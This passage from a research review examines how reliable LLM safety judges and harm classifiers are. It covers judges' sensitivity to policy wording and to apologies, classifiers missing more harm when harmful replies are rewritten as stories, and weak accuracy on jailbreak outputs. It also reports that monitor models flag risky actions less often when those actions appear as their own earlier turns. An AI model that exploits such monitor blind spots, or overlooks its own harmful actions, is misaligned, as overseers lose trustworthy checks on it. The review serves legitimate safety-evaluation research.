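Alloula and colleagues don't break these results down by model size or reasoning. The individual scores suggest that general ability doesn't determine how well a judge adapts to new definitions, since GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. Judges that adapted to one variant tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. How well judges adapted didn't correlate significantly with their accuracy under the basic definition, but with only 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant.

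The experiment provides even less evidence about reasoning, because the prompt told judges to give a verdict without explaining it. Reasoning might help a lot here, as it did for the Qwen 3 models in the *YuFeng-XGuard* tests with changed categories of harm.

### Training from written principles

Constitutional AI assumes that the judge applies the principle in its prompt. If the judge instead applies its own standard regardless of the prompt, editing the principles will barely change the labels, and drawing from 16 of them will add little variety. The assistant would then learn the values of whoever trained the judge, and the developer would wrongly believe it was learning the written principles.

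It's unclear how far this applies to the original experiments. Alloula and colleagues tested finished assistants and safety classifiers, whereas Bai and colleagues took most of their labels from a plain pretrained model. A model without safety training may have a weaker standard of its own and follow a stated one more readily. Kundu and colleagues found that different principles produced preference models with different strengths, so their judge must have responded to the principles to some extent. A developer could test a judge by having it label the same pairs under two conflicting principles and counting how many labels change.

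Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that responded much more strongly to a change of rule in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Four small commercial models judged records of AI agents' actions. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. Weng and colleagues deliberately made half of their main sample ambiguous, up from about 10% of the original collection. An item was ambiguous if its human label under a strict standard differed from its label under a lenient one. If half of the items in the policy test were also ambiguous, a judge should have changed about 50% of its judgments, so 71% was too many and 32% too few. It may also be easier for a judge to become more lenient overall than to treat a whole category of harm as safe.

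Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did, but 31% of the changes in its verdicts still came from an equivalent rewording of the policy on a clear-cut case. Alloula and colleagues found that three rewordings of their prompt left most judges' accuracy about the same, though individual verdicts can change in both directions without affecting accuracy.

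### Apologies, length and style

A judge can also score well by relying on features that usually go with safe replies. Suppose half the replies in a test are safe, 80% of the safe ones open with an apology, and none of the harmful ones do. A judge that only looked for apologies would score 90%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured apologies even more strongly than GPT-4o did, choosing the apologetic copy of a reply by a net 97%. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judge compared replies from two different models and the researchers added an apology to one model's replies. The table shows how many points the apology added to that model's win rate.

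| Model family | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Command R | 1 | −8 |
| Mistral | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 12 |

Apologies affected the larger judge less in four of the five families, and affected the two GPT-4o models about equally. Larger judges therefore seem to be less affected by apologies in realistic comparisons, although size didn't reliably reduce position bias in the same study. The larger judges also generally agreed more with human annotators, but agreement was only 62–71% across all judges and below 60% on self-harm.

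Length mattered much less. When a model reworded replies to make them longer without changing their meaning, win rates moved by about two points at most. The preference for long replies found in earlier studies may have been a preference for extra content. Invented references to authoritative sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and a closing offer of further help barely changed them.

Combining judges with opposite biases reduced these effects. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama favoured opposite positions. This panel was more robust than the others they tried, but apologies and the order of the replies still influenced its verdicts.

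There is little evidence on whether reasoning protects a judge of harm from such cues. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant statements to the prompt, for example that 90% of people preferred one of the replies, and checked whether the verdict changed. When told what most people preferred, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model kept its verdict on safety items 90.3% of the time without thinking and 93.7% with it. For statements about who had written a reply, or random facts about the author, thinking raised this rate by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The safety items were only part of a sample of 1,000, so these smaller gains could be due to chance. The study tested longer replies only on other subjects and didn't test apologies.

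Classifiers trained to find harm can also miss it when a reply's style changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the new versions matched the original labels on at least 99% of items. Bullet points made little difference to the four classifiers, but three of them missed more harmful replies when these were written as stories. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard.

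WildGuard missed six of the 50 harmful replies on the stories, up from one, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also raised fewer false alarms. With only 50 harmful replies, the exact rate of missed harm is uncertain. Still, the example shows that accuracy can stay nearly the same while a classifier's errors shift toward missed harm, the more dangerous kind. The fourth classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed no more harm on the stories but raised more false alarms.

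### Replies unlike those in the test set

The four classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged replies that differed from the data their developers had tested them on. The replies came from four models and five methods of eliciting harmful output, some of which produce garbled or unusual text. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the classifier JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the method. Changing its threshold for calling a reply harmful would therefore not have helped much.

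Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For direct harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some combinations of model and method had only about 100 replies, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

Accuracy falls less on unfamiliar replies than these scores indicate, because the set contains only replies that another judge had flagged. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone, researchers could compare the classifiers' accuracy on this set with their accuracy on ordinary replies selected in the same way.

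A search for replies that a judge labels harmful also turns up harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Coin Flip* found that methods relying on many attempts looked much more successful than they were. Training an assistant against a judge favours the opposite mistake, harmful replies that the judge wrongly scores as safe. As the assistant changes, its replies also become less like those the developer used to test the judge.

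Neither this study nor Eiras and colleagues' tested large general models or compared judges with and without reasoning, so neither shows whether such judges are more accurate on unfamiliar replies. Alloula and colleagues did test strong general models and found that rankings changed between test sets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the worst judges on the multilingual set but had the highest F1 on the new terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. Developers would need to test a judge in each language they plan to use it in.

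### Judging its own replies

Some training methods have a model judge its own replies, so any tendency to favour them (self-preference) could affect what it learns. Self-preference is hard to measure because the model's replies may be better than the alternatives. If they are better in 80% of comparisons, an unbiased judge should pick them 80% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for counting such justified choices as bias.

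A better test of whether judges favour their own answers uses questions with known answers and includes only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own answers in these cases, and that writing out long reasoning made this less common. But a strong model's wrong answers are mostly on hard questions, where it might misjudge anyone's answer. Comparing how often other judges prefer the same wrong answers would help separate bias from difficulty.

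According to earlier work cited in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), hiding the author's name isn't enough to stop a model from favoring its own replies. The model may rate them higher because they match the style it was trained to write in. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce this bias by changing the style of replies and the data used in later training. None of these results is about judging whether a reply is harmful.

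The closest evidence on harm comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which models assessed the risk and correctness of actions in coding and tool use. Models failed to report problems more often when an action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't by itself cause this bias. Developers often test models used as monitors on fixed examples instead of the models' own actions, which can make the monitors look more reliable than they are in use.

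Constitutional AI is partly protected from both problems. Its prompt presents the replies as options in a question, not as the judge's earlier turns. Both replies also come from the same assistant, so an equal preference for each would cancel out. Ding and colleagues' method is more exposed because it uses each model's verdicts on its own replies directly as the reward. But adding the same bonus to every reply wouldn't change which one scored best. The greater danger is that a model may not recognise the kinds of harm it tends to produce, in which case self-training would never correct them. Researchers could test for this by having people label a model's replies and checking whether the model misses more of the harm in them than an equally accurate judge from another developer.
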